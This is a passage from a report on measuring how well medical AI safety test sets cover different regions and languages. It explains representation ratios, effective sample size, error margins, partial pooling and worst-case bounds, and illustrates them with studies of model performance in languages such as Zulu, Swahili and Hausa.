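representation ratio = w_g ÷ p_g

A ratio of 1 means that a stratum has its proportional share. Region B's ratio is 0.05 ÷ 0.40 = 0.125, so B has one eighth of the cases it would have in a proportional test set (50 instead of 400). Region A's ratio is 0.95 ÷ 0.60, or about 1.58.

The calculation works for any characteristic with a known population share. Along with SimpleQA, Zahra and colleagues examined 600 conversations from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare the answers of two models. English accounted for 76.3% of the prompts but an estimated 25.9% of the world's internet users, so its ratio is about 2.9. The ratio for all other languages together is about 0.32.

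The ratio is easy to explain and shows which groups have too few cases for their size, but it doesn't show whether they have enough to support a conclusion. Region B would still have a ratio of 0.125 in a test set with 50,000 cases from B and 950,000 from A, although 50,000 cases would be plenty. It would have the same ratio in a set of 20 cases with only one from B.

**Total variation distance.** An auditor with 200 strata has 200 ratios and may want a single number. Total variation distance adds up the differences between the two sets of shares, ignoring their signs, and halves the total:

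distance = ½ × Σ |w_g − p_g|

In the example, this is ½ × (|0.95 − 0.60| + |0.05 − 0.40|) = 0.35, so 35% of the cases, or 350 out of 1,000, would have to come from a different region for the test set to match the population. The result is 0 for a perfect match and 1 if the test set and the population share no strata.

The published and reweighted scores can differ by at most the distance multiplied by the gap between the best and worst regional scores. Here that is 0.35 × (97 − 60) = 12.95 points, which is exactly the difference between the published 95.15% and the reweighted 82.2%. The difference always equals this limit when there are two regions and is usually smaller when there are more. If every stratum's share is correct, an auditor who doesn't know the regional scores can still say that the published figure is within 35 points of the right one.

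The measure is a weak warning about particular groups. Suppose that half of B's patients live in towns and half in the countryside, and that all 50 cases come from the towns. If town and countryside are separate strata, the distance is ½ × (0.35 + 0.15 + 0.20), which is still 0.35. It would be the same if the 50 cases had been split between town and countryside, even though the countryside now has no cases and a fifth of the target population. If a stratum with 1% of the population disappears from a test set that otherwise matches perfectly, the distance rises only to 0.01.

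**Effective sample size.** Reweighting corrects the shares but makes the result less precise, because a few cases have to stand in for many people. After reweighting, each case from B counts for 0.8% of the total and each case from A for about 0.06%, so one unusual case in B matters almost 13 times as much. The effective sample size is the number of cases in a proportional test set that would give an equally precise average:

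effective sample size = 1 ÷ Σ (p_g² ÷ n_g)

In the example, the effective sample size is 1 ÷ (0.36/950 + 0.16/50), or about 279. The 1,000-case test set provides as much information about the target population as roughly 279 cases sampled in proportion to that population.

This measure is useful for deciding which cases to collect next. Adding 50 cases from B would raise the effective sample size from 279 to about 505, while adding 50 from A would raise it only to 281.

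The formula assumes that answers vary equally from case to case in both regions. In the example they vary more in B, where the model is often wrong, so the true figure is nearer 146. The usual 95% margin of error is about 5.5 points either way for the reweighted score and 1.2 points for the published score, but the published score estimates performance for the wrong population.

Near-copies can also inflate the result. If a developer made B's 50 cases by writing ten versions of each of five originals, the formula would still give 279, but counting only the originals gives about 31. The error is worse when a region is missing and the program hides it. With no cases from B, the formula divides by zero, which exposes the problem. But a program that silently drops B and rescales the remaining shares will report an effective sample size of 950, wrongly suggesting that coverage has improved.

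**Share of the population with enough cases.** The last measure is closest to the definition of coverage used in this report. The auditor chooses a minimum number of cases, then adds up the population shares of all the strata that reach it:

population covered = Σ p_g, over the strata where n_g is at least the minimum

The minimum number of cases per region depends on how precise the answer has to be. Estimating a region's safety to within 10 percentage points, at the usual 95% confidence and without knowing roughly what the result will be, takes 97 independent cases. Only region A has that many, so the test set covers 60% of the target population. With a margin of 15 points, the minimum falls to 43 cases, both regions meet it, and coverage is 100%. A coverage figure is therefore hard to interpret without the minimum used to compute it.

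The previous section's plan, with 200 combinations of language, level of care and patient group, would need 19,400 cases at 97 per combination. HealthBench has 5,000 conversations, enough to fill at most 51 of those combinations.

A hard cutoff of 97 cases counts a stratum with 96 the same as one with none, and a stratum with 97 the same as one with thousands. The total also doesn't show who is missing. If a test set covers 95% of a population, the rest could be small, scattered groups or everyone who speaks a particular language, so the auditor should list the strata that failed next to the total.

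These measures can disagree, as the table shows for four possible test sets with the same target population.

| Cases from A and B | B's representation ratio | Total variation distance | Effective sample size | Population in regions with at least 97 cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 950 and 50 | 0.125 | 0.35 | 279 | 60% |
| 9,500 and 500 | 0.125 | 0.35 | 2,794 | 100% |
| 60 and 40 | 1 | 0 | 100 | 0% |
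| 500 and 500 | 1.25 | 0.10 | 962 | 100% |

The test set with 60 and 40 cases has the best proportions, but it is too small to support strong conclusions about either region. The set with 9,500 and 500 has badly skewed proportions, yet it can support a conclusion about B, and reweighting can correct its average. For the original budget of 1,000 cases, an even split is the best of these designs for learning about each region, even though it gives B more than its proportional share.

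All four measures depend on how the auditor draws the strata. If the auditor merges A and B into one region, the original test set has a representation ratio of 1, a distance of 0, an effective sample size of 1,000 and complete coverage. This is a good reason to fix the list of strata before the audit, as the previous section recommended. The measures also do not reflect the quality of the cases, so a badly translated question counts as much as one that a local nurse wrote.

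### Measures based on languages

Researchers in language technology have faced a similar problem for longer, because speech recognition, translation and other tools work well in a few dozen languages and poorly or not at all in thousands. They have developed measures that combine how well a tool works in each language with how many people speak it:

overall score = Σ d_l × u_l, where d_l = n_l^τ ÷ Σ n_l^τ

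Here n_l is the number of speakers of language l (not the number of cases), and u_l is how well the tool works in that language, from 0 to 1. The exponent τ controls how much the number of speakers matters. At τ = 1 every speaker counts equally, and at τ = 0 every language counts equally. If regions A and B each had their own language, the model's overall safety would be 82.2% at τ = 1, the same as the reweighted score, and 78.5% at τ = 0.

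An auditor can measure a test set's coverage, instead of a tool's performance, by setting u_l to 1 for languages with enough cases and 0 for the rest. The result then depends heavily on the choice of τ. *Grounding Clinical AI Competency in Human Cognition Through the Clinical World* (2026) describes GlobMed, a collection of medical questions in 12 languages that represent about 75% of the world's population. If each language has enough questions, GlobMed's coverage is about 75% when counted by speakers but about 0.2% when counted by languages, because the world has roughly 7,000 languages.

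Neither figure alone is much use to a health ministry. Counting speakers favors the largest languages, so a developer can reach a high total without testing any language that has only a million speakers. Counting languages gives one with 500 speakers the same weight as Hindi, so the result is close to zero for almost any test set a team could afford to build. Intermediate values of τ are a compromise, but no value is a natural choice, and few readers will know what the result means.

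Both versions also group people who share a language but depend on different health systems. An auditor can avoid this by applying the same formula to combinations of language and health system, using the number of patients in each.

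## Testing the groups that the test set includes

In the simplest disaggregated evaluation, researchers average a model's results separately for each group. But many groups are small, and an average over 20 or 50 cases can be far from the model's true average for that group. In a more careful evaluation, researchers compare groups on matched cases where possible, count different kinds of error separately, give a margin of error for each group, and report the worst group's result next to the overall average.

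### Two models with the same average

*HealMed* (2026) illustrates what an overall average leaves out. The test has 1,000 medical questions in nine languages. For each language other than English, two medical experts corrected machine translations of the questions, and these corrections changed some scores. Three hundred of the questions are multiple-choice, mostly from medical exams, and another 300 ask whether one medical statement follows from another. The researchers tested 14 models on these 600 questions.

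They then compared "higher-resource" languages, which have plenty of digital text and data (English, German, Spanish, Portuguese, Japanese and Chinese), with "lower-resource" ones (Thai, Swahili and Zulu). The table gives results for four of the models. Its figures for single languages were calculated from the published scores.

| Model | Average of nine languages | Gap between the two language groups | English | Swahili | Zulu |
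|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 82.9% | 1.9 points | 84.2% | 82.7% | 78.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 82.6% | 5.5 points | 85.8% | 82.1% | 72.6% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 65.3% | 9.7 points | 70.8% | 61.3% | 49.8% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 65.0% | 26.8 points | 77.0% | 45.3% | 25.7% |

Gemma and Qwen2.5, two older models that anyone can download, have similar average scores. But Gemma gets about twice as many questions right in Zulu, while Qwen2.5 scores 6 points higher in English. A hospital in Durban that saw only the averages would have no reason to prefer either one.

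The gap between the two language groups can also mislead, because it is a difference between averages. Across the 14 models, accuracy was 5.9 points lower in Thai than in English, about the same loss as in Japanese or Chinese. The loss was 15.4 points in Swahili and 28.9 in Zulu. The lower-resource group's score averages Thai, Swahili and Zulu, so it is higher than the score for Zulu alone. Claude Sonnet 5's gap between the groups is only 5.5 points, but its accuracy is 13 points lower in Zulu than in English. A report should therefore give its worst result for a single stratum, such as Zulu, rather than for a broad category.

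Newer models did much better. The five proprietary models, released between April 2025 and June 2026, had the five smallest gaps, from 1.9 to 5.5 points. All five averaged at least 79% in the lower-resource languages, while none of the other nine exceeded 60%. Even so, each of the five scored between 6 and 13 points lower in Zulu than in English. Extra medical training did not solve the problem, since three models that had it showed gaps of 13.6 to 20.8 points.

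Exam questions measure safety only indirectly. The remaining 400 questions in *HealMed* require a written answer, which a model grader scored from 1 to 5 on several criteria, including safety. Across ten models, 16.6% of answers in Swahili and 22.5% in Zulu got a safety score of 2 or lower. GPT-5.4's overall scores were about equal in the two language groups. Medical experts checked the grader only in Chinese, Japanese and Thai, so the Swahili and Zulu figures are less certain.

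*Safety That Does Not Transfer* (Oladimeji, Olawuyi and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar difference between models in Hausa. On its scale, a correct answer scores 2 and an actively harmful one scores −1. Small models that can run on a local computer averaged 1.57 in English and −0.03 in Hausa. A leading model fell only from 2.00 to 1.75 and gave no harmful answers in either language. Results therefore need a breakdown by deployment tier, meaning the class of model actually run in a setting, as well as by language, because a clinic that has to work offline can't use the leading model.

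### Matched cases

If a model scores lower on Hausa cases than on English ones, the Hausa cases may simply be harder. Evaluators can rule this out by using the same cases in both languages, as *HealMed* does.

Matching also makes the comparison more precise. Suppose that evaluators write 100 cases in both English and Hausa, and a model answers 90 safely in English and 80 in Hausa. With two unrelated sets of 100 cases, the 95% margin of error on the 10-point difference would be 9.8 points, so the true difference could be close to zero. With matched cases, the evaluators can look at how each pair came out. Say that 12 cases were safe only in English, 2 were safe only in Hausa and the other 86 had the same result in both. The margin is then

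margin = 1.96 × √[(b + c)/n − ((b − c)/n)²] ÷ √n

where b and c are the 12 and 2 cases that differed and n is 100. This gives 7.1 points. The improvement comes from the fact that a case that is hard in one language tends to be hard in the other. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends the same method for comparing two models on one test set.

In *Prompting language influences diagnostic reasoning and accuracy of large language models*, Bazoge, Corvellec and colleagues (2026) wrote 180 cases in French at Nantes University Hospital in France, translated them into English and gave both versions to five models, the newest from 2025. Two doctors scored the answers from 0 to 18. Four models scored lower in French, by averages of 0.37 to 0.91 points. For the fifth, OpenAI's o3, the difference was 0.08 points, with a 95% interval from −0.12 to 0.27.

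That interval makes it unlikely that o3 has an average French disadvantage of more than about a quarter of a point. This is much more useful than reporting only that the difference was not statistically significant, which could just mean that the test was too small. The interval doesn't rule out a few dangerous answers in French, since these would hardly change an average over 180 cases.

A case from Boston still reflects Boston's diseases, medicines and hospitals after it is translated into Hausa. Evaluators therefore also need cases from Kano to estimate how safe the model is in Kano, even though those cases have no exact match elsewhere.

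### Different kinds of error

An answer can be false, leave out something important or treat an emergency as routine. If evaluators combine these failures into one accuracy figure, two groups can look equally well served when they aren't.

In *MIRA*, Xu, Yang and colleagues (2026) started with 60 low-risk health questions, such as the age limits for a vaccine. They wrote each one in Chinese and English, in formal and colloquial style, and with more or less medical vocabulary. They also varied the openings and framings, which produced 72 versions of each question, or 4,320 prompts in total. They tested five models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and DeepSeek V4 Pro.

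The models answered all the questions, and two medically trained reviewers found no factual errors in a sample of 230 answers. A test of factual accuracy alone would have found no difference between groups. But answers to questions with less medical vocabulary omitted more of the important information and practical advice. This effect was small, roughly 0.1 points on a five-point scale, but all five models showed it. The effect of language varied by model, and results for Chinese were not always worse.

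Some wrong answers may not be medical errors. In *HealMed*, the open model Qwen3 32B got one of 75 Zulu questions right in one multiple-choice set, far fewer than random guessing would have, probably because many of its replies did not contain a usable letter. The instructions asked for one letter and nothing else. A patient might still have received a sensible reply, or no usable reply. Evaluators can find out which by counting unreadable answers separately and reading some of them.

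### What a small group can show

Suppose a model gives no harmful answers to the 39 malaria queries that Rajkomar and colleagues found in their six test sets. If its true rate of harmful answers is r, the chance of 39 clean answers in a row is (1 − r)³⁹. Setting this equal to 5% and solving for r gives

r = 1 − 0.05^(1/39) = 7.4%

So a model that harms one malaria patient in 14 could plausibly complete the test without a mistake. The same calculation gives these upper bounds for other numbers of cases.

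| Cases with no harmful answer | Highest plausible rate of harm (95% upper bound) |
|---|---|
| 10 | 25.9% |
| 39 | 7.4% |
| 50 | 5.8% |
| 100 | 3.0% |
| 299 | 1.0% |
| 2,995 | 0.1% |

If a model gives no harmful answers in a group's test cases, the 95% upper limit on its rate of harmful answers is about 3 divided by the number of cases. Showing that the rate is below 1% takes 299 cases without a harmful answer, or 473 if one answer is harmful. For mistakes that could kill, even 1% may be too high. Few test sets will have 299 cases for every stratum, so for most small groups evaluators can only hope to detect high failure rates. The calculation also assumes that the cases are a random sample of what patients in the group ask, so safe answers to 299 textbook cases of malaria are weak evidence about how the model handles confusing ones.

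The usual formula for a margin of error is particularly bad here. For a proportion p in n cases, it is

margin = 1.96 × √[p(1 − p)/n]

When a model gives no harmful answers, p is 0, so the margin is also 0, which wrongly suggests certainty. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, tested this formula on thousands of simulated test sets. Its 95% intervals should contain the true value 95% of the time, but they did so 92.5% of the time with 100 questions and less often with fewer.

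Bowyer and colleagues recommend either a simple Bayesian interval or the Wilson interval, which is

[p + z²/2n ± z × √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)] ÷ (1 + z²/n), with z = 1.96

In the invented two-region example, responses were safe in 97% of region A's 950 cases (Wilson interval 95.7% to 97.9%) and 60% of region B's 50 cases (46% to 72%). A report that includes the 95.15% average should also include, beside it, the worst region's score, interval and number of cases.

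Some organizations avoid the problem by not reporting small groups. The National Assessment of Educational Progress, a set of tests of American schoolchildren, publishes averages only for groups that include at least 62 students. In *Small Area Bayesian Dynamic Borrowing*, Yavuz and Kaplan (2026) note that in some years more than 40 states had no published results for American Indian and Alaska Native students. A similar rule in a clinical safety test would have removed region B from the report. Publishing the wide interval, or writing "too few cases to judge", is better because it lets readers see the coverage gap.

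### Several versions of one case

All of these calculations assume independent cases, so they need a correction when a test set contains several versions of each case, as NOHARM does. The standard one, due to the statistician Leslie Kish, divides the number of answers by

design effect = 1 + ρ × (m − 1)

where m is the number of versions per case and ρ is the correlation between results on versions of one case. At ρ = 0 every version counts as a new case, and at ρ = 1 all the versions together count as one. With six versions and a correlation of 0.5, the design effect is 3.5, so 174 answers carry about as much information as 50 independent ones.

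Translating a question also adds less information than writing a new one. Miller examined a mathematics test with 250 questions in ten languages. Treating the 2,500 items as versions of 250 questions, rather than as independent questions, made the margin of error 1.88 times as large. The test was therefore about as informative as 700 independent questions (2,500 ÷ 1.88²).

One solution is to average the scores for all versions of each case and then calculate the margin from those averages. Another is to estimate the margin by repeatedly drawing random samples of cases, keeping all versions of each case together. *evalci* (2026), a software library for comparing language models, uses this second method. Both methods become unreliable with few original cases, and *GYROval* (2026) cites a common minimum of about 50.

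Asking a model the same question repeatedly is useful because it may answer safely four times and dangerously the fifth. But repetition only measures performance on that question more precisely. To show that the rate of harm in a region is below 1%, evaluators still need 299 different cases from that region.

### False alarms

Checking many groups makes it likely that at least one will look bad by chance. If the tests are independent and use a 5% significance level, a model that is equally safe in 20 groups has a 64% chance of at least one false alarm (1 − 0.95²⁰). *HealMed* covers 14 models and nine languages, which allows 819 comparisons between two models in one language. If there were no real differences, about 41 of these would appear significant at the 5% level.

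The 6-point difference between GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 5 in Zulu is borderline. The 95% margin is about 5 points if the two sets of answers are treated as independent, so the difference would be significant as a single comparison planned in advance. It is less convincing when someone picks it out of a table.

The simplest correction for multiple comparisons, called Bonferroni, divides the significance level by the number of comparisons, so with 20 groups and a level of 0.05, a result needs a p-value below 0.0025. (A p-value is the chance of a difference at least as large as the one observed if there were no real difference.) The Holm method is slightly less strict. It compares the smallest p-value with 0.05/20, the next with 0.05/19 and so on, flagging groups until it reaches a p-value that is too large. The Benjamini–Hochberg method instead limits the expected share of false alarms among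 the groups it flags. It finds the largest k for which the k-th smallest p-value is at most 0.05 × k/20, then flags the k groups with the smallest p-values.

Suppose the five smallest p-values are 0.001, 0.004, 0.006, 0.009 and 0.012, and the other 15 are above 0.05. Bonferroni and Holm flag only one group, but Benjamini–Hochberg flags all five. Benjamini–Hochberg usually makes more sense for safety testing, because a false alarm leads to some extra testing, while a missed failure can lead to deaths. With any of these methods, evaluators have to include every comparison they made, as *evalci* does, and not just the ones they want to report.

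Chance also exaggerates the worst result. If a model's true safety rate is 90% in each of 20 groups, and the test set has 50 cases from each, the lowest of the 20 scores will average about 81%. *De-biasing "bias" measurement* (2022) shows that several common measures of the difference between groups are too high on average for this reason.

Small groups are especially likely to rank worst or best. Tu and Gilthorpe's *The most dangerous hospital or the most dangerous equation?* (2007) examined death rates at 152 English hospital organizations after a newspaper named those with the highest and lowest. The rates varied more among small organizations, as expected from chance alone.

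The best check on a group's bad result is to write new cases for that group and test again. The new cases were not used to single out the group, so their average is not biased by that selection. Until the new results are in, a health service can avoid using the model for that group if the possible harm is severe.

### Partial pooling

Evaluators with many small groups face a choice between two poor estimates. A group's own average may be mostly noise, while the overall average ignores any real difference between groups. Partial pooling is a compromise:

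estimate = k × group's own average + (1 − k) × overall average

k = τ² ÷ (τ² + σ²/n)

Here n is the number of cases in the group, σ² is the variance between cases and τ² is the variance of the true scores between groups. The group's own average gets more weight when the group is large or when groups are known to differ a lot.

*Cross-classified Multilevel Analysis of Individual Heterogeneity and Discriminatory Accuracy (MAIHDA)* applies a version of this to deaths after heart attacks at 68 Swedish hospitals. The raw death rates ranged from 3.45% to 17.32%. Partial pooling narrowed the range to between 6.27% and 12.21%, because much of the original spread was probably chance.

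There is good evidence that the method works on average. *Precise Model Benchmarking with Only a Few Observations* (2024) found that a form of partial pooling gave more precise estimates for small groups than each group's own average did. In *SureMap*, Khodak, Mackey and colleagues (2024) improved their estimates further by using results from other organizations that had tested the same model. These organizations need to share only summary statistics, which would suit hospitals that cannot release patients' records.

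Partial pooling can hide a real failure. Suppose a model's safety score averages 95% across many regions, and the true regional scores have a standard deviation of 5 points. In one region, the model is safe in only 6 of 10 cases. With the variance implied by the overall average, σ² = 0.95 × 0.05, the weight k on the region's own result is about 0.34, and the pooled estimate is 83%. If the region's true rate is 60%, the estimate hides about two thirds of its shortfall from the average. With 50 cases and the same 60% result, the estimate would be 70%.

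Accurate estimates and reliable intervals can require different methods. Yavuz and Kaplan tested a standard partial-pooling method on simulated school results. Its 95% intervals contained the true average for small groups only 72% of the time when the states were similar, and 50% when they were very different. Their own method estimates from the data how much information to borrow for each characteristic, and its intervals contained the true average 93% of the time in both situations. But its typical error was about 11 points on a 500-point scale, compared with 5 to 7 for the standard method.

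In safety testing, partial pooling is most useful for deciding which groups to test next. Evaluators should not use a pooled estimate to declare a model safe for a group whose own results are bad. If they publish a pooled estimate, they should include the group's raw score and number of cases beside it.

### A failure that looked like consistency

Albattra, Bahgat and colleagues (2026), in *HerHealthEval*, found a severe failure in two languages, and it barely showed in overall accuracy. They built 90 cases from questions about menstruation, hormonal conditions and fertility in existing datasets. Each case has six forms, including a clinical version, an everyday one, a hesitant one and one that deliberately leaves out important details. All six are in English, French and Modern Standard Arabic, so each language has 540 items.

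For each item, a model had to classify the problem, decide whether the patient should see a doctor or the matter was routine, and say whether it needed more information. The main safety measure was under-triage, which means treating a patient's problem as less urgent than it is, measured as the share of "see a doctor" items that the model labeled routine. Consistency was the share of cases in which the model gave all six forms the same risk label.

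The researchers began with Qwen3.5 9B, a small open model, and trained it further on women's health questions in all three languages.

| Version of the model | Under-triage, English | Under-triage, French | Under-triage, Arabic | Risk accuracy, French | Consistency, French |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.718 | 0.632 | 0.638 | 0.685 | 0.544 |
| After multilingual training | 0.711 | 0.994 | 0.994 | 0.646 | 0.978 |
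| After retraining with corrected labels | 0.590 | 0.572 | 0.558 | 0.677 | 0.467 |

After the multilingual training, the model missed about 173 of the 174 "see a doctor" items in both French and Arabic. An English-only test would have found almost no change. Accuracy also gave little warning. In French it fell by only 4 points because most of the items were routine, so a model that called everything routine would have been right 64.4% of the time. Consistency, normally a good sign, rose to almost 98% because the model was giving nearly every patient the same answer.

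The cause was a mistake in the training labels, which a keyword program had assigned by searching the doctors' answers for English phrases about seeing a doctor. When the researchers ran the program on French and Arabic translations, it missed the equivalent phrases and labeled most of the answers routine, and the model learned to do the same.

To test this explanation, the researchers derived each label once from the English answer, copied it to the translations and retrained the model with everything else unchanged. Under-triage fell below its original level in all three languages, which is strong evidence that the labels, rather than multilingual training in general, caused the collapse. However, the retrained model still recognized none of the deliberately vague English items as needing clarification, compared with 86% before any extra training.

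A keyword program also derived the reference labels used to score the models from English answers, and no clinician decided which of the 90 patients needed a doctor. If an answer ended with a routine phrase such as "consult your doctor", the program could have marked a minor problem as one that needed a visit, so the English under-triage rate of about 0.71 may be too high or too low. Wrong labels cannot explain the jump to 0.994, because the items and their labels were the same before and after training. They could explain some of the improvement after retraining, because much the same rule produced both the labels the model learned from and the labels used to score it.

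The 174 "see a doctor" items come from only 29 cases, each written in six forms, and Albattra and colleagues acknowledge that their significance tests do not account for this. The collapse is too large for this to matter much. Even if each case counts as one result, and the case with the one correct answer counts as a complete success, the lower bound on the French under-triage rate is about 85%. Smaller differences, such as the one between 0.632 before training and 0.572 after the correction, could easily be due to chance.

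## Judging regions for which there are no test cases

When a test set has no cases from a region, there are no results from that region to average, pool or put a margin of error around. A health ministry may still have to decide whether to allow the model there before anyone can write new cases. Results from other regions can help, but how much they help depends on what the ministry is willing to assume.

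### Worst-case bounds

In the invented example, region A has 60% of the patients, and the model is safe in 97% of A's cases. Suppose now that nobody has tested region B, which has the other 40%. B's true safety rate could be anything from 0 to 100%, so the overall rate lies between

0.60 × 97% + 0.40 × 0% = 58.2%

and

0.60 × 97% + 0.40 × 100% = 98.2%

Economists call this approach partial identification and the two limits worst-case bounds. Manski (2026), in *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined*, traces the formal method to his own work of 1989 on missing data. For a safety rate, the general rule is

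tested share × tested rate ≤ overall rate ≤ tested share × tested rate + untested share

The width of the range always equals the untested share of the population, which is 40 points here. Collecting more cases from A would hardly narrow it. With 950 cases, sampling error moves each limit by less than a point, and even with a million the range would still be 40 points wide.

A range this wide can settle some decisions, even if it seems pointless. A ministry that requires 99% safety overall can reject the model immediately, because even a perfect record in B would give only 98.2%. A ministry that requires 90% can calculate that the model must be safe in at least 79.5% of B's cases, and then ask whether that is plausible. The statistician William Cochran and two colleagues proposed a similar treatment of missing survey answers in 1954, but according to Manski, Cochran later judged the resulting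 error figures too large to be useful.

The bounds are much less useful to people in B. If B had only 5% of the patients, the overall rate would lie between 92.15% and 97.15%, so the model would pass the 90% requirement even if every answer in B were unsafe. The rate within B could still be anywhere from 0 to 100%.

Publishing A's 97% as the score for everyone avoids the wide range by assuming that the model is equally safe in B. This is a version of the missing-at-random assumption, which Manski considers rarely credible outside an ideal randomized experiment. It is especially doubtful here because a region with few digital records and little medical text online is likely to be missing from test sets, and models are likely to know less about it for the same reasons. If B's true rate is 60%, as in the original example, the assumption overstates overall safety by almost 15 points.

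Many assumptions fall between these extremes. For example, if B is no safer than A but at most 20 points less safe, the overall rate is between 89% and 97%. Stronger assumptions give narrower but less credible ranges, a trade-off Manski calls the Law of Decreasing Credibility. The 20-point limit therefore needs some supporting evidence.

### Borrowing from a similar region

One source of evidence is a tested region that resembles the untested one, but it is not obvious which resemblances matter. For example, an evaluator might use Arabic results to predict Hausa ones because the two languages belong to the same family. *Evaluating Metalinguistic Knowledge in Large Language Models across the World's Languages* (2026) tested three models on questions about the world's languages and tried to predict their accuracy for each language. The amount of digital material was the best predictor and language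 family was the worst, which is a reason for caution. This evidence is indirect, because the questions were about the languages and were not medical questions asked in them.

Evaluators can check a similarity assumption by hiding the results for a tested region, predicting them from the other regions, and comparing the prediction with the real score. In *HealMed*, the loss relative to English for each of the three lower-resource languages can be predicted from the average loss for the other two. This prediction is off by 2 points for Swahili, 16 for Thai, and 18 for Zulu. For GPT-5.4 alone, the Zulu prediction is off by only about 4.5 points. How well a similarity assumption holds may therefore depend heavily on the model.

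Assuming that regions are alike can also help when evaluators have only a range for each region, perhaps because they tested some kinds of cases and not others. Manski gives a medical example with three doctors, whose patients' survival rates lie in the ranges 40–70%, 20–60% and 50–100%. If all three groups of patients have the same survival rate, it must be between 50% and 60%, where the three ranges overlap. If the ranges had not overlapped, the assumption would have been false. The same reasoning works for regions, though overlapping ranges don't prove that the regions are alike.

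### Predicting from many tested languages

With enough tested regions, researchers can fit a statistical model instead of choosing a single neighbor. Enevoldsen, Herchert and colleagues (2026) did this for school mathematics in *Multilingual GSM-Symbolic*. They turned 100 word problems into templates with changeable names and numbers, and native speakers translated and adapted them into 15 languages. The researchers then tested a range of open models and estimated how the chance of a correct answer depends on the model's size, whether it reasons at length before answering, and two features of the language: the number of web pages in that language in Common Crawl (a public web archive) and how much its grammar differs from that of English.

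Simplified, the equation for a given model is

log-odds of a correct answer = constant + 0.77 × web resources − 0.25 × distance from English

where the log-odds are ln(p/(1 − p)) for a probability p, and each feature is in standard deviations. If a model would otherwise answer 80% of the problems correctly, a language with one standard deviation fewer resources lowers that to about 65%. One standard deviation more distance lowers it to about 76%. The lack of resources did less damage to larger models and to those that reasoned first.

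To check the equation, the researchers left out each language in turn and predicted its results from the other 14.

| Prediction for a left-out language | Typical error with no local problems | Typical error with 10 local templates |
|---|---|---|
| Average of all models | 3.2 points | 2.4 points |
| One particular model | 6.0 points | 4.2 points |

These predictions are good, but a hospital has to choose a particular model, and each model's performance is harder to predict. The language features explain 92% of the variation between languages but only 23% of the remaining variation in how particular models do in particular languages. In one of the worst misses, the equation predicted that Apertus-70B, an open Swiss model, would get about 75% of the problems right in English, but the model got 23%.

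Clinical safety is probably harder to predict than mathematical performance. Enevoldsen and colleagues chose mathematics because the right answer is the same everywhere, and they note that recommended drugs can differ by region. They also checked their method on 15 languages, none of them indigenous to sub-Saharan Africa, so a forecast for Hausa would go beyond what they tested.

Digital resources would not have predicted the result of Wong's headache experiment either, since Japanese has far more digital text than Hindi but the model gave the same advice in both languages. An equation based on web pages and grammar does not account for where the model infers the patient lives.

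Evaluators could add clinical features, such as malaria rates or whether a country's guidelines are online. They would then need many tested regions, because an equation with as many features as regions can fit every tested region perfectly and still predict a new one badly. Tested regions also tend to have more records, doctors and online text, so errors on tested regions left out of the fit probably understate the errors for untested regions.

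The errors are still useful for setting a range. Suppose an equation predicts 85% safety for B and has missed left-out regions by as much as 15 points. A cautious forecast for B is then 70% to 100%, which puts the overall rate between 86.2% and 98.2%. That overall range is less than a third as wide as the worst-case range, but the forecast for B is still too wide to justify using the model there without further tests.

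### The Hausa study

Oladimeji and colleagues tested whether correct answers in English predict correct answers in Hausa, which tens of millions of people speak in northern Nigeria and the Sahel. They wrote 12 questions in English, four each on malaria, sickle cell disease (an inherited blood disorder) and tuberculosis. A fluent speaker wrote matching versions in Hausa.

Each disease had four questions. One was about treatment in general. Another described an emergency, such as a child with malaria who was unable to drink. A third invited a dangerous answer. For example, a tuberculosis patient who feels well after two months asks whether they can stop treatment, which normally lasts six. The last was about whether a traditional remedy would be enough.

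The researchers ran five small models on their own hardware, in the kind of compressed versions an offline clinic might use. Each has 4 to 9 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside it), and two, MedGemma 4B and BioMistral, had extra medical training. The researchers also tested one leading model from Google's Gemini family over the internet.

Two fluent Hausa speakers graded all the answers against Nigeria's national guidelines, without seeing each other's scores. They gave 2 points for a correct answer, 1 for a partially correct one, 0 for one that was wrong, missing or unintelligible, and −1 for one that was actively harmful. Recommending chloroquine for malaria, which the guidelines prohibit, counted as harmful.

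| Average correctness | English | Hausa |
|---|---|---|
| Five small models | 1.57 | −0.03 |
| Leading model | 2.00 | 1.75 |
| Malaria questions, all models | 1.25 | 0.15 |
| Sickle cell questions, all models | 1.85 | −0.30 |
| Tuberculosis questions, all models | 1.67 | 0.33 |

Every small model scored much worse in Hausa than in English. Gemma 2 9B held up best, falling from 1.83 to 0.67. Qwen2.5 7B had the same English score but fell to −0.33, so the English scores did not show which of the two would be safer in Hausa. The two medical models did no better than the others.

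MedGemma 4B and Llama 3.1 8B also failed in different ways. MedGemma ran out of time on most of the Hausa questions, while Llama answered a substantial minority of them in Swahili, an unrelated language. A patient is unlikely to act on a missing answer or one in the wrong language. Fluent but wrong advice is more dangerous, but an average score near zero can come from either kind of failure.

Sickle cell disease had the best English score and the worst Hausa score, so someone who used English results to decide where the models were safest in Hausa would have picked the wrong disease. One sickle cell question was flawed because it named a traditional remedy with a Yoruba word, *agbo*, that seems to have confused the models. But even if all five small models scored −1 on that question, their other 15 Hausa answers about sickle cell disease would average about −0.07, which is still lower than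 for malaria or tuberculosis.

The evidence about the leading model is much thinner than the table suggests. Some calls to the model failed because of service errors, and Oladimeji and colleagues left those out. They count 128 answers in total, including 120 from the five small models (5 models × 12 questions × 2 languages). That leaves eight from the leading model, four in each language, and the published averages are possible only if all eight were about tuberculosis. The model's drop from 2.00 to 1.75 therefore comes from a single Hausa answer that scored 1 instead of 2. Four answers without harm are compatible with a true harm rate as high as 53%, by the same calculation as for the 39 malaria queries in the previous section.

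The rest of the study is also small, covering one language pair and asking each model only four questions per disease. Neither grader had clinical qualifications. The second grader's scores gave the small models a Hausa average of 0.18, compared with −0.03 from the first, and the two often disagreed about which answers were harmful, so it is uncertain whether the true average is below zero. Both graders found a large gap between the small models and the leading one. The paper's reference list still contains reminders to verify the edition and year of the guidelines.

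Oladimeji and colleagues conclude that the problem comes from the class of model, not from Hausa. Four tuberculosis questions are too few to establish that, but the Swahili and Zulu results in *HealMed* support the same conclusion. Neither study separates the effects of model size, compression, age and training, so a newer small model might do considerably better.

### Two opposite presumptions

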